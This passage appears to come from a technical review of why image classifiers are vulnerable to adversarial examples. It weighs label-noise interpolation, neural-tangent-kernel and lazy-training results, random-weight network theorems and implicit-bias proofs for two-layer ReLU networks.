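To test whether wrong labels make real networks more fragile, Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to a share of the training images in MNIST and CIFAR-10 and trained several standard architectures on them. On both datasets, adversarial error rose sharply as the share of random labels increased, while ordinary error rose much more slowly. Paleka and Sanyal read off the plots for DenseNet121, a deep image network, that with 10% label noise, an attack of radius 0.004, about one step on the 0–255 colour scale, caused 80% error on CIFAR-10. With 70% noise, a radius of 0.001 was enough.

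The distances measured by Yang and colleagues don't directly apply here, because a random label can be assigned to a training image that closely resembles a test image of the same class. But Paleka and Sanyal's plots of CIFAR-10 distances show that images of the same class are not much closer together than images of different classes. A ball of radius 0.004 will therefore rarely contain any training image.

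The relationship between radius and noise doesn't fit the nearby-label argument either. If the data had k dimensions, dividing the radius by four would require 4ᵏ times as many wrong labels to keep one within the radius. In the experiment, seven times as much noise offset a radius four times smaller, which gives k = 1.4. Paleka and Sanyal call a value below two unrealistic for CIFAR-10.

A simpler experiment by Sanyal and colleagues shows the harm developing during training. They took one image of a 0 and one of a 1 from MNIST, made 4,000 noisy copies, and flipped some of the labels. When the noise was low, the network couldn't fit the wrong labels, and both ordinary and adversarial error stayed low. With moderate pixel noise (variance 0.3), adversarial error rose rapidly once the network began to fit wrong labels, while ordinary error stayed very low. At iteration 20 of one run, the network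 had fitted only the correctly labelled images, and it had far fewer adversarial examples than at iteration 160, when it had fitted them all.

Most of the adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training images in the network's last internal layer. Sanyal and colleagues take this as confirmation of their theorem, but the theorem is about distances between the images themselves. At a noise variance of 0.3, two copies of the same digit typically differ by more than 0.5 at a given pixel, and the attack could change each pixel by only 0.25, so no training image was within reach. The closeness came from how the network represents the images, so the experiment is better evidence for an effect of what the network learned than for the nearby-label argument.

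Paleka and Sanyal suggest how this could happen. Suppose all the data lie on a line in a plane, and the network fits a wrong label at one point on it. The region where the network gives the wrong answer may be very narrow on the line but wide just above it, like a T standing on the line. Inputs well to the side of the wrong label are then safe from attacks along the line but not from a small push upwards. Paleka and Sanyal prove that classifiers of this shape can have a large adversarial risk with only about 1/η training examples, where η is the share of wrong labels. If a classifier keeps its errors narrow everywhere, its risk shrinks with the radius.

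Paleka and Sanyal also trained a small network with 1,000 hidden units on 50 points with three coordinates. The correct label depended only on the first coordinate, the third barely varied, and they flipped 10% of the labels. As in the linear model, the network was vulnerable in the direction in which the data barely varied. In three runs, changing the third coordinate by at most 0.04 was enough to change the network's answer for almost any input. Three runs on 50 points don't show how large image networks behave, and Paleka and Sanyal only conjectured a general result for networks with one hidden layer.

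### Human mistakes do less harm than random ones

The experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 placed wrong labels at random, which is close to the worst case. Paleka and Sanyal compared random placement with placement by an adversary trying to make every interpolating classifier as fragile as possible. Random placement causes at least half as much adversarial risk as the adversary's if the attack radius is twice as large and the training set is larger by a logarithmic factor.

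People mostly mislabel unusual images, which can do much less harm than mislabeling images at random. In an example by Paleka and Sanyal, half of all inputs belong to a few common groups and the other half are spread over very many rare ones. Each wrong label in a rare group endangers only a tiny share of inputs, so a classifier can fit all of these labels and remain robust. The same number of wrong labels spread evenly over all inputs makes every interpolating classifier fragile.

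They tested this on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which a majority vote of three human annotators decided each label. The vote differed from the original labels, which they treated as correct, for about 9% of CIFAR-10 images and 40% of CIFAR-100 images. They trained ResNet34 networks to fit the voted labels exactly, and trained others on either the original labels or labels with random errors at the same rates. On both datasets, random errors harmed robustness more than human errors did. On CIFAR-10, the network that had fitted the human errors was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels.

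The mislabelled CIFAR-10 images also had higher memorisation scores, which measure how much worse a network does on an image when that image is left out of training. Unusual images typically have high scores, so this result fits the explanation, which requires the mislabelled images to be unusual.

This result greatly weakens the case for wrong labels as the main cause. If adding human errors to 9% of the labels hardly changes a network's robustness, removing the mistakes already in CIFAR-10 is unlikely to change it much either, unless those mistakes are far more common or more harmful than the added ones.

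### What remains without the noise

Sanyal and colleagues found wrong labels in the original MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets, but they report that removing them is not enough to make a network robust. Training on the original labels does not protect a network either, since the ordinary CIFAR-10 network has zero robust accuracy.

A defender of the interpolation account can reply that correctly labelled examples may also act like noise. A rare kind of cat that appears once in the training set is much like a dog with the wrong label, because the network has to memorise both, and memorising either could cause the same damage. Sanyal and colleagues found that adversarial training leaves both kinds of example unfitted, so the network loses some accuracy on similar rare images in the test set. Networks trained on correct labels therefore show that fragility doesn't require wrong labels, but they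 aren't evidence that fitting is harmless in general.

Adversarially trained networks also fit more wrong labels than the headline result suggests. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST. An ordinary network fitted every label, while an adversarially trained one failed to fit 997 labels, 994 of which were wrong. If they used all 60,000 training images, about 8,100 labels were wrong, so the adversarially trained network still fitted about 7,100 of them.

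Models that don't fit their training data exactly provide a stronger test. Stopping training early helped in the experiment with noisy copies of two digits, in the fuel-economy example, and in the networks that Donhauser and colleagues trained to tell 1s from 3s. These gains support the claim that exact fitting adds to fragility, but they come from small problems and don't show that stopping early makes a large image network robust. The linear MNIST classifier that Szegedy and colleagues attacked was fragile even though it didn't fit all its training digits.

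Larger datasets raise a further difficulty for interpolation theory. *Benign Overfitting in Classification* reports that a ResNet overfits benignly on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet, where fitting noise also harms ordinary accuracy. ImageNet networks therefore lack the benign overfitting that the linear theory explains, yet universal perturbations fool them on most images. CLIP is also fragile, although it is unlikely to have memorised all of the hundreds of millions of captioned images OpenAI trained it on.

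Sanyal and colleagues name a second cause, the features a network uses to represent its inputs. They construct a problem with noisy labels and two families of classifiers. The best classifier in one family can't fit the noise, but it makes no errors, even under attacks of radius just below 1/4. The other family can fit every label and still predict perfectly on ordinary inputs, but any member that does so has an adversarial risk of at least 10% at every radius above zero. They prove a similar result for a problem without label noise. In experiments, networks that learned to distinguish finer subclasses had higher robust accuracy than networks trained only on the broad classes, which suggests that the features a network learns matter even when its labels are correct.

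## Do deep networks behave enough like kernel models for the linear results to apply?

The linear proofs cover models whose features are fixed before training, and training only sets the weight of each feature. Deep networks also learn their features, so the proofs may not hold for them. Very wide networks are a partial exception. If such a network starts from random weights of the usual size and is trained in small steps, its features hardly change, and it behaves almost exactly like a linear model with very many features.

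### How a wide network becomes linear in its weights

Take a network with one hidden layer of m units and the output

f(x) = (1/√m) × the sum over all units of a·max(0, w·x).

Each unit has its own weight vector w and sign a, which is +1 or −1. A unit is active on an input x when w·x is positive. Suppose x has length 1, every coordinate of w starts as a random number with variance 1, and training changes only the vectors w.

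1. Moving one active unit's w by 1/√m in the best direction changes the output by only 1/m, because the formula divides by √m again.
2. About half the units are active, so moving all of them this way changes the output by about 1/2. Fitting a label therefore requires each unit to move by only a small multiple of 1/√m.
3. With 10,000 units, 1/√m is 0.01, while w·x typically starts with a size of about 1. Fewer than one unit in a hundred starts close enough to zero for a move of 0.01 to switch it on or off.
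4. As long as no unit switches, the output is a linear function of the weights.

For a very wide network this gives the approximation

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + g(x)·(w − w₀),

where w now stands for all the weights together, w₀ for their starting values, and g(x) for the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at the start. The approximation is linear in the weights but not in x. Training it is ordinary linear regression with g(x) in place of the input.

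The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the dot product g(x)·g(x′), which measures how similar two inputs are for the network. In the example, it equals x·x′ times the share of units that are active for both inputs. Two inputs at an angle of 60 degrees have a dot product of 0.5, and a third of the units are active for both, so their kernel value is 1/6, compared with 1/2 for an input and itself. In an infinitely wide network, that share depends only on the angle, so the kernel is the same for any random draw of the initial weights.

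*What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (Tsilivis and Kempe, 2022) describes what such a network predicts after long training with squared error. Its average prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of the kernel values between that input and the training inputs, with coefficients that make it reproduce every training label. Gradient descent fits the labels with the smallest possible total change in the network's weights, so the wide network is a minimum-norm interpolator, like the model in the linear proofs.

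Researchers call this kind of training lazy. In the feature-learning regime, the weights move far enough to change which inputs each unit responds to, so g(x) and the kernel change too. Narrower networks and larger learning steps make feature learning more likely.

### Hao and Zhang's theorem for lazy networks

Hao and Zhang extend their linear theorem to networks with one hidden layer in the lazy regime. All the weights start as independent standard normal numbers, and gradient descent with a small step size fits noisy labels exactly. As the training set grows, the ordinary error goes to zero and the adversarial risk grows without limit, at any fixed perturbation radius α. Up to a constant factor, the adversarial risk is at least

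α²σ² × nT/l²,

where σ² and n are again the noise variance and the number of training examples, l is the total variance of the inputs, and T is the part of l that lies in the low-variance tail. If the tail holds most of the variance, this is about α²σ²n/l, the same formula as for the simple linear model.

The theorem requires several assumptions about the size of the network and the data. The table compares these assumptions with CIFAR-10; p is the number of input coordinates.

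| Assumption | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| The number of hidden units grows faster than p² | p² is about 9.4 million |
| p grows faster than n | 3,072 coordinates, 50,000 training images |
| l grows faster than n^(3/4), while the largest variance stays fixed | l is at most 3,072 times the largest variance, and n^(3/4) is about 3,340 |
| The label noise has mean zero and a fixed variance | Most labels are correct |
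| The true function is a linearized network with weights near w₀ | Unknown |

The theorem's conditions are mostly about growth, so a single dataset can't strictly violate them. But CIFAR-10 has far more images than coordinates, while the theorem assumes the reverse, and few practical networks have layers with millions of units. The lower bound on adversarial risk can also grow slowly. In Hao and Zhang's example, p is n² and the total variance is about n^(4/5), so the bound grows as n^(1/5), and raising it tenfold takes 100,000 times as much data.

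Hao and Zhang note that their σ² includes both label noise and whatever part of the true function a linearized network cannot express. Even if every label is correct, a lazy network that fits the labels exactly could therefore store this misfit in its weights as if it were noise. Their proof doesn't cover this case, because the theorem requires the noise to average zero at every input, and the misfit at a given input is fixed, so it doesn't average out.

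The most important assumption is lazy training. Hao and Zhang's proof is about the linear approximation, so it applies to a real network only if that approximation stays accurate throughout training.

### Attacks computed without the network

Tsilivis and Kempe tested whether the kernel predicts a real network's weaknesses. They trained wide two-layer networks with a small learning rate on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 photographs of cars and planes. They then attacked each network using its own gradient and, separately, the gradient of the kernel's prediction, which they could calculate from the architecture and training data without knowing the trained weights.

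The two gradients pointed in very similar directions throughout training. The kernel's attack reduced accuracy about as much as the network's own, and by the end both reduced robust accuracy to 0%. Tsilivis and Kempe had added no label noise. For networks trained this way, the kernel reproduces almost all of the fragility.

The kernel also shows which parts of the fit are fragile. Tsilivis and Kempe split the kernel's prediction into a sum of features, one for each eigenvector of the matrix of kernel values between training images. Each eigenvector is a pattern of values across the training set, and the time the network takes to learn that pattern is inversely proportional to its eigenvalue.

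Features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust. One seemed to represent an image's dominant colour and another its horizontal edges. Many features with smaller eigenvalues predicted the label better than chance but failed under attack, and they looked random to a person. The network therefore learns mostly robust features first and fragile ones later.

This order resembles the linear account. Fitting a pattern with eigenvalue λ takes weights with a squared length proportional to 1/λ, so the patterns learned last need the largest weights, as did noise stored in faint coordinates. To fit the data exactly, the network must learn every pattern. But unlike stored noise, many of the fragile features help the network classify new images. Tsilivis and Kempe also built kernel models from the robust features alone, and these were not both usefully accurate and robust. If the last stages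 of fitting caused most of the vulnerability to adversarial examples, leaving them out should have worked better.

### The kernel changes in ordinary training

Tsilivis and Kempe then trained a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with ordinary settings and recalculated its kernel during training. (A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image.) The kernel's direction changed substantially early on, then more slowly, and the kernel kept growing late in training. The network was not lazy, so a kernel calculated from its starting weights would not describe it.

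Training could still become lazy later, once the kernel has mostly stopped changing. In *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022) tracked the kernel of ResNet-18, a standard image network, during 100 passes through CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The kernel was close to its final form within about 30 passes. From then on, the network behaved much like a linear model with features it had learned from the data.

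An experiment by Loo and colleagues counts against the idea that the linear theory applies to the learned kernel. They took a network's kernel after 100 passes of ordinary training, froze it, and trained a new linear model on it using unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, the new model had a robust accuracy of about 41% at a radius of 4/255, although the result varied by about ten points between runs. The original network's robust accuracy was essentially zero. On CIFAR-100, the new model reached about 14%.

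Their explanation is that the network had fitted nearly all its training data by the time its kernel became robust, so most of its output came from earlier, more fragile kernels. If that is right, the fragility depends on which features fitted the data and when, which a theory with one fixed kernel leaves out. A model that is linear in its weights can also be fairly robust. With adversarial training on a frozen kernel, Loo and colleagues reached 76.1% at the same radius. These figures come from a standard gradient attack, and a stronger one might lower them.

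El Harzli and Grau (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks as Near-Zero Eigenvalues in the Empirical Kernel of Neural Networks*, use a kernel derived from the trained network instead of assuming a fixed one. Mercer's theorem lets them write this kernel as a sum of terms, each with its own eigenvalue. They prove that adversarial examples are the inputs that produce eigenvalues near zero, for networks that fit their training data exactly and meet mild conditions on their architecture. These inputs are extremely rare, yet there is one close to almost every test image. This would explain how a network can do well on ordinary tests, which almost never include such inputs.

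They checked this with two attacks that look for the smallest change to an input that flips its label. These were DeepFool, which repeatedly steps towards an estimate of the nearest decision boundary, and the more recent Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB). In both fully connected and convolutional networks, the attacks consistently moved the distribution of eigenvalues towards zero.

The result describes adversarial examples in networks that interpolate, but it doesn't show that interpolation creates them. A test of that would have to compare these networks with others whose training stopped before they fit all their data. If attacks moved the eigenvalues of both in the same way, interpolation would not be the reason.

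### Networks that have fitted nothing

A network with random weights has not fitted any labels, so its behaviour shows how fragile the network is before training. It also has no correct predictions that a perturbation could make wrong, so the theorems about such networks concern how small a change to an input can flip the sign of the output.

Even a linear function with random weights is vulnerable to small perturbations. Suppose an input has d coordinates of size about 1, so that its length is about √d, and each weight has variance 1/d. The positive and negative terms of w·x mostly cancel, leaving an output of about 1. The weight vector also has a length of about 1, so moving the input a distance of about 1 against it flips the sign. That distance is about 1/√d of the input's length, or 1.8% for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.26% for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

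This extends to a network if its output is no larger than about 1, its gradient with respect to the input has length at least about 1, and the gradient doesn't shrink much nearby. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, first proved that these conditions hold for networks of fixed depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. (ReLU is the function max(0, z) from the example above.) For almost any input, following the gradient flips the output within a relative distance of 1/√d, up to a logarithmic factor. The weakness comes from the network rather than the data, because the theorem holds for any distribution of inputs, including those for which a robust classifier exists.

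In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved that one large gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example in these networks, even when they are much wider than the input, as long as their width is not exponential in the input dimension. They showed that the gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than the length of the input vector, so the network is almost linear on the scale of the attack. This supports the linearity argument by Goodfellow and colleagues, at least for random weights. They also showed that in ReLU networks a single direction, computed from the weights alone, works for different inputs, so random networks have universal perturbations too.

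In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) extended the result to any fixed number of layers, provided that no layer is exponentially wider than another. They also proved that some very deep random networks have no adversarial examples, because the functions they compute are nearly constant.

These proofs all limited the network's width, so they didn't cover the infinitely wide networks of kernel theory. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the limit and allowed many activation functions besides ReLU. The gradient is hard to analyze because it depends on the same random weights as the output. They split each weight vector into a part along the input, which determines how strongly the unit responds, and a part perpendicular to the input, which is independent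 of that response. This let them calculate how the output changes along the gradient without having to show that the network is nearly linear in every direction.

Most image classifiers are convolutional, and the proofs for these came later. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, used a geometric argument about rotating the input. For some activation functions, half of all rotations give a positive output and half a negative one. In high dimensions, almost every rotation is close to any set that contains half of them, so a small rotation is usually enough to change the output's sign. The argument doesn't show how to find the perturbation. Its bound on the perturbation's size also depends on the number of values at each position. With only a few, such as the three colour values of a pixel, the bound is larger than the norm of the image.

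In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) lowered the bound on this distance to a relative size of about 1/√d, where d is the number of input values, and showed that a single gradient step finds the perturbation with at least 95% probability. No general theorem could do much better, because a random linear function already requires a perturbation of that size. The main step in their proof breaks each convolutional layer into small independent pieces with a Fourier decomposition and shows that no piece stretches its input by more than a constant factor, which keeps the gradient stable near the input. The theorem assumes fixed depth and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. It also requires many values at each position and doesn't allow that number to rise much from layer to layer, whereas image networks often go from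 three colours to 64 filters in their first layer.

### From random weights to trained ones

A network's output can therefore be fragile even if the network was never fitted to data. But the random-weight theorems don't rule out the narrower claim that *accurate* networks are fragile only if they interpolate, because a random network is no more accurate than guessing. The linear MNIST classifier that Szegedy and colleagues attacked is better evidence against that claim, since it was accurate and fragile but could not fit all its training digits.

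In the lazy regime, the argument about random weights also covers trained networks. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, consider every two-layer ReLU network in which each hidden unit's weight vector has moved from its starting value by at most a constant times 1/√m, where m is the number of hidden units. With high probability over the starting weights, a single gradient step flips the output of any such network at a given input. The step's size is about 1/√d relative to the input's norm, where d is the input dimension. At least 90% of inputs are vulnerable to perturbations of that size, up to logarithmic factors in the size.

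The theorem applies whatever the labels were and however the network was trained, including by adversarial training, so a lazy network is easy to fool even if it learned only from correct labels. Hao and Zhang prove that fitting noise can make the damage grow without limit.

Wang and colleagues' theorem also assumes sizes far from those used in practice. For inputs with d coordinates, it requires a width of at least d^2.4 and at most a constant times exp(d^0.24). If that constant is 1, the lower bound for a CIFAR-10 network is about 234 million hidden units and the upper bound is about 960. Both conditions can then be met only when the input has at least about three million coordinates.

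There are stronger reasons to doubt that random weights explain the fragility of trained networks. In the linear calculation, 1/√d is small because random weights are unrelated to the input, so the terms of w·x cancel. Training aligns the weights with the data. For a linear function, the relative distance to the boundary is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the weights and the input, so if the cosine is 0.2, an attacker must move the input by 20% of its length. This is why Tanay and Griffin could build a linear classifier without adversarial examples, even though it had as many coordinates as a fragile one. Daniely and Schacham did find adversarial perturbations in networks trained to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. Most were a few units long for images of length 28, which is small but well above the one unit (1/28 of the image's length) that the simple random calculation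 suggests.

Random weights do not explain transfer either. Two networks with independent random weights have nearly perpendicular gradients, so a perturbation made for one hardly affects the other. But perturbations made for one trained image network often work on others with different architectures and starting weights, so much of the shared weakness must come from what the networks learned.

Wang and colleagues found that robust accuracy rose when the weights could move further from their starting values. In ordinary image networks, the weights move far enough to change the kernel substantially, yet these networks can still have zero robust accuracy. Some of the initial randomness may remain in directions that training never corrects. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves that gradient methods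 leave two-layer networks with large gradients perpendicular to the data, and that starting from smaller weights can make those networks more robust.

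## Why does gradient descent find fragile two-layer networks when robust ones exist?

Kernel theory describes networks whose weights stay close to their starting values. If a classifier trains for long enough with one of the usual losses, its weights move away from those values and keep growing, because once the network labels every training example correctly, it can always lower its loss by making all its weights larger. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, point out that the decision boundary might then keep moving forever, changing the network's robustness as it moves. Ji and Telgarsky, as well as Lyu and Li (2019) in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that the boundary settles for a broad class of networks and derived conditions that the final network satisfies. Those conditions are specific enough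 to prove that some two-layer networks end up fragile, even though robust two-layer networks fit the same data.

### Where long training leads

Let f(x; θ) be the output of a network with parameters θ, and let each label y be +1 or −1. The network labels x correctly if y·f(x; θ) is positive. The exponential loss is the sum of e^(−y·f(x; θ)) over the training examples. The logistic loss, the usual choice for two classes, replaces each term with ln(1 + e^(−y·f(x; θ))), which is almost the same when y·f(x; θ) is large.

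The theorem has two main conditions:

- The network is homogeneous, which means that multiplying all its parameters by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^L for some fixed L. ReLU networks have this property if they have no connections that skip layers and no offsets after the first layer. (An offset is a constant added to a unit's input. Most papers call it a bias.)
- At some point in training, the loss falls below what a single misclassified example would contribute, which is at least 1 for the exponential loss and ln 2 for the logistic loss. Every training example is then on the correct side.

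From that point, gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, drives the loss to zero and the length of θ to infinity. The direction of θ converges, and only the direction affects the labels, because rescaling θ never changes the sign of the output. The limit points in the direction of a stationary point of this problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y·f(x; θ) ≥ 1 for every training example.

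Solving this problem is equivalent to maximizing the normalized margin, which is the smallest y·f in the training set divided by ‖θ‖^L. Lyu and Li's proof shows that a smoothed version of this margin, ln(1/loss)/‖θ‖^L, never decreases once the loss is below the threshold. They left open whether the direction converges to a single limit, and Ji and Telgarsky later proved that it does.

The stationary points are called KKT points, after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker. At a KKT point, each training example has a multiplier λ ≥ 0, and θ equals the sum over all examples of λ·y times the gradient of f with respect to θ. Only examples exactly on the margin, where y·f = 1, can have a positive multiplier. Every largest-margin solution is a KKT point, but convergence to a KKT point doesn't guarantee the largest margin, as *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes.

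The theorem holds for any width and any starting weights from which training reaches the loss threshold. It therefore covers networks that learn their features, which the kernel results could not cover.

### A large margin is not a large distance

For a linear classifier, maximising the margin maximises robustness on the training data. The distance from x to the boundary is y·(w·x)/‖w‖, so the shortest w that gives every example y·(w·x) ≥ 1 puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest example. A network with a hidden layer can have large parameters and still be hard to fool, because ‖θ‖ includes every parameter, while the output near a given input depends only on the units that are active there or that a small perturbation can switch on.

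Suppose inputs have d = 10,000 coordinates and fall into k = 100 tight clusters. The cluster centres are at right angles to one another and each has length 100, so any two are about 141 apart. Fifty clusters are labelled +1 and fifty are labelled −1. For now, the training set is just the 100 centres.

Three two-layer ReLU networks give exactly the right output, +1 or −1, at every centre μ:

- **Separate detectors.** Each cluster has its own hidden unit, with weights 2μ/d and an offset of −1. The unit's input is 2 − 1 = 1 at its own centre and −1 at every other centre, where it stays off. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, use this construction to prove that a robust network exists.
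- **Detectors without offsets.** Each cluster has its own unit, with weights μ/d. At other centres its input is exactly zero.
- **Averaging.** One unit adds up the fifty positive centres, divided by d, and a second unit does the same for the negative ones. The output is the first minus the second.

The table gives the squared length of θ for each network, with each unit's incoming and outgoing weights rescaled against each other to make θ as short as possible. The last column shows how far an attacker must move a centre to reach the opposite label.

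| Network | Hidden units | Squared length of θ | Distance to the opposite label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate detectors | 100 | 200 | 71 |
| Detectors without offsets | 100 | 2 | 14 |
| Averaging | 2 | 0.28 | 10 |

The network with the shortest θ, and so the largest margin, is the easiest to fool. Most of the length of the robust network's θ comes from its offsets, but even if they didn't count toward the length, its squared length would be 4, still 14 times that of the averaging network's θ.

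An attacker can fool the averaging network at a positive centre by subtracting 1% of every positive centre from the input and adding 1% of every negative one. Each of these 100 changes lowers the output by 0.01, so together they lower it from 1 to 0. Each change has length 1, and because the changes are at right angles to each other, their combined length is only √100 = 10.

The same perturbation lowers the output of the separate detectors from 1 to only 0.98. The units for the other clusters are well below their thresholds and don't respond, so the attacker has to go halfway to a negative centre, a distance of 71. (Halving the input, a move of 50, brings the output to zero but not below.)

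Lyu and Li had suggested that longer training might make networks more robust, because the normalized margin of a fully connected ReLU network is a lower bound on the distance to the boundary. In their experiments with image networks, longer training noticeably improved robustness on both training and test images. The example is consistent with the bound but shows how loose it can be. The normalized margin here is one divided by the squared length of θ. It guarantees a distance of 3.5 for the averaging network, whose actual distance is 10, and only 0.005 for the separate detectors, whose actual distance is 71. Training that increases the margin therefore raises the guaranteed distance, but it can miss a network whose actual distance is much larger.

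### Every KKT point is fragile

The table alone doesn't show that gradient descent would find the averaging network rather than the robust one. Vardi and colleagues proved that every KKT point is fragile under certain conditions on the data. They assume m training inputs of length √d, with at least a share c in each class. The inputs must also be nearly at right angles, with m at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where p is the largest absolute dot product between any two of them.

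Under these conditions, there is a network of separate detectors that an attacker can fool only with a perturbation of length proportional to √d. Yet at every KKT point, a single vector z is enough to flip the network's predictions on all m training examples, and its length is at most a constant times √(d/(c²m)). This vector points in the direction of the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label.

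The proof starts from the KKT equations for one hidden unit with weights w, offset b and outgoing weight v:

w = v × the sum over training examples of λ·y·s·x

b = v × the sum over training examples of λ·y·s

Here s is 1 if the unit is active on that example, 0 if it is off, and any value in between if it is exactly at its threshold. Every unit's weight vector is therefore a weighted sum of training inputs. The separate detectors do not satisfy the second equation, which requires a unit that is active only on one example of its own sign to have an offset of zero or above. Their offsets are −1.

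Take a positive example x and subtract z from it. The argument then has four steps:

1. Every training example lies exactly on the margin. If one had an output beyond it, its multiplier would be zero and no unit's weights would contain it. Its output would have to come from its overlaps with other examples, and these are too small.
2. Subtracting z lowers the input to every unit with a positive outgoing weight. Such a unit contains positive examples with positive coefficients and negative examples with negative ones, and so does z, so their dot product is positive.
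3. Subtracting z raises the input to every unit with a negative outgoing weight. Some of these units may be off at x, but the KKT equations don't let them be far below their thresholds. A small part of z is enough to bring them all up to the threshold.
4. The rest of z turns these units on. They must produce an output of −1 on each negative example, and because the examples barely overlap, they need a separate contribution from each one. The attacker collects all these contributions at once, so the output falls at a rate proportional to the number of negative examples.

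By the fourth step, the attacker needs only about 1/(cm) times the signed sum of the examples. That sum has length about √(md), so the perturbation has length about √(d/(c²m)).

With the numbers from the example, these steps show that a KKT network of any width flips within a distance of about 20 from every centre. Adjusting the averaging network by about half a percent makes it an exact KKT point, and it still flips at a distance of 10. Training that reaches any KKT point therefore produces a network that flips at no more than a third of the distance needed to flip the separate detectors.

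This first theorem covers only attacks on the training examples, and it requires fewer training examples than input coordinates. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes both restrictions. Its inputs come from k clusters with nearly orthogonal centres of length √d. Each input is a cluster centre plus random variation with standard deviation σ ≤ 1 in every coordinate, and all inputs from a cluster have the same label.

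The training set needs at least k·ln²(d) points, about 8,500 in the example, mainly so that it includes every cluster. With high probability, every KKT network then labels almost all new inputs correctly, however many parameters it has. But a perturbation along the signed sum of the cluster centres, of length at most a constant times √(d/(c²k)), flips the network's label for almost all of those inputs. If the two classes have equal numbers of clusters, this bound is of order √(d/k), which is 10 in the example. A network of separate detectors is just as accurate and withstands perturbations of length up to √d/8.

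The constants in these bounds are loose. For d = 10,000, √d/8 is only 12.5, although the detectors tolerate perturbations of up to 71 at the cluster centres. The theorem compares how the distance from the examples to the decision boundary changes as the number of clusters grows. For the robust network, this distance stays proportional to √d, while for the trained one it keeps shrinking. The bound doesn't depend on the number of examples per cluster, so collecting more data from the same clusters doesn't help.

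### One perturbation for all inputs and all networks

The attacker's vector depends on the cluster centres, not on the particular input or network. The theorem therefore reproduces several facts about real networks that any explanation of adversarial examples has to account for.

Almost every input is vulnerable to the same perturbation z, except that the attacker must subtract it from positive inputs and add it to negative ones. This resembles the universal patterns that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found, though each of those was the same for every image. With two balanced classes, adding one fixed vector regardless of the label would fool the network on only about half the inputs.

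The same perturbation also works against networks trained on separate samples from the same clusters, even if their widths and starting weights differ. This could explain why perturbations transferred between the networks that Szegedy and colleagues trained on separate halves of MNIST. The halves had no mislabelled digits in common but contained the same kinds of digit.

Making the network wider does not make it more robust. Vardi and colleagues trained two-layer networks with between 100 and 8,000 hidden units, using as many examples as input dimensions. The perturbation needed to flip every example on the margin was almost the same size at every width.

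They also tested training sets far larger than their theorem allows. The inputs were random points on a sphere in 100 to 1,000 dimensions, with up to d^1.5 of them, or about 31,600 at the largest size. One perturbation, much shorter than √d, still flipped every example on the margin. In all but the smallest training sets, where every example was on the margin, at least 92% were. (They counted an example as on the margin if its output was within 10% of the smallest.)

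### Fragility without label noise

Every label in the theorem by Frei and colleagues is correct. Only the inputs are random, and the clusters are so far apart that this randomness never makes a label ambiguous. The fragility must therefore have a different cause than in Hao and Zhang's linear model, where it comes from stored noise.

All three networks in the table fit the training data perfectly, so exact fitting doesn't explain why some are robust and others fragile either. Frei and colleagues make a similar comparison with the nearest-neighbour rule, which also fits every training label. When the clusters are tight, this rule labels new inputs correctly and can be fooled only by perturbations of size proportional to √d. A network trained by gradient flow on the same data is just as accurate but can be fooled by much smaller perturbations.

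A preference for small parameters has opposite effects in the two theories. In noisy linear regression, the minimum-norm solution is less vulnerable to Euclidean attacks than any other linear model that fits the labels. In the two-layer problem, the same preference leads training away from the robust solutions that exist. The averaging network behaves almost exactly like a linear classifier, and no linear classifier can achieve a distance greater than 10 on these centres. A network could achieve seven times that distance by using its hidden layer, but gradient flow makes little use of it.

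The experiments by Vardi and colleagues are weaker evidence on this point than the theorems because all the labels were random. A network trained on random labels can only memorise noise, so its fragility could come from that memorisation, from the preference for a large margin, or from both.

The theorems also don't rule out a role for interpolation in a broader sense. The KKT conditions describe a network only after it has fitted every training example and trained for much longer, so they don't show whether stopping training earlier would make the network less fragile. They also don't show how much more fragile label noise would make it. Frei and colleagues limit the size of the training set because, with exponentially many examples, some inputs would fall so far from their own cluster that they would act like mislabelled ones. They call the behaviour of interpolating networks under label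 noise a very difficult open problem.

### Data, depth and training time

The requirement that clusters be nearly orthogonal is severe at realistic sizes. Random inputs with 10,000 coordinates and length 100 typically have dot products of up to about 260, so the first theorem covers only about a dozen of them. For the 100 orthogonal clusters of the example, Frei and colleagues' condition limits σ to about 0.0024, so the inputs in a cluster must lie within about 0.24 of its centre, while the centres are 141 apart. With σ = 1, even two clusters need inputs with about 1.4 million coordinates, nearly ten times as many as a 224-by-224-pixel colour image has. The experiments on larger training sets suggest that the effect extends far beyond the cases the proofs cover.

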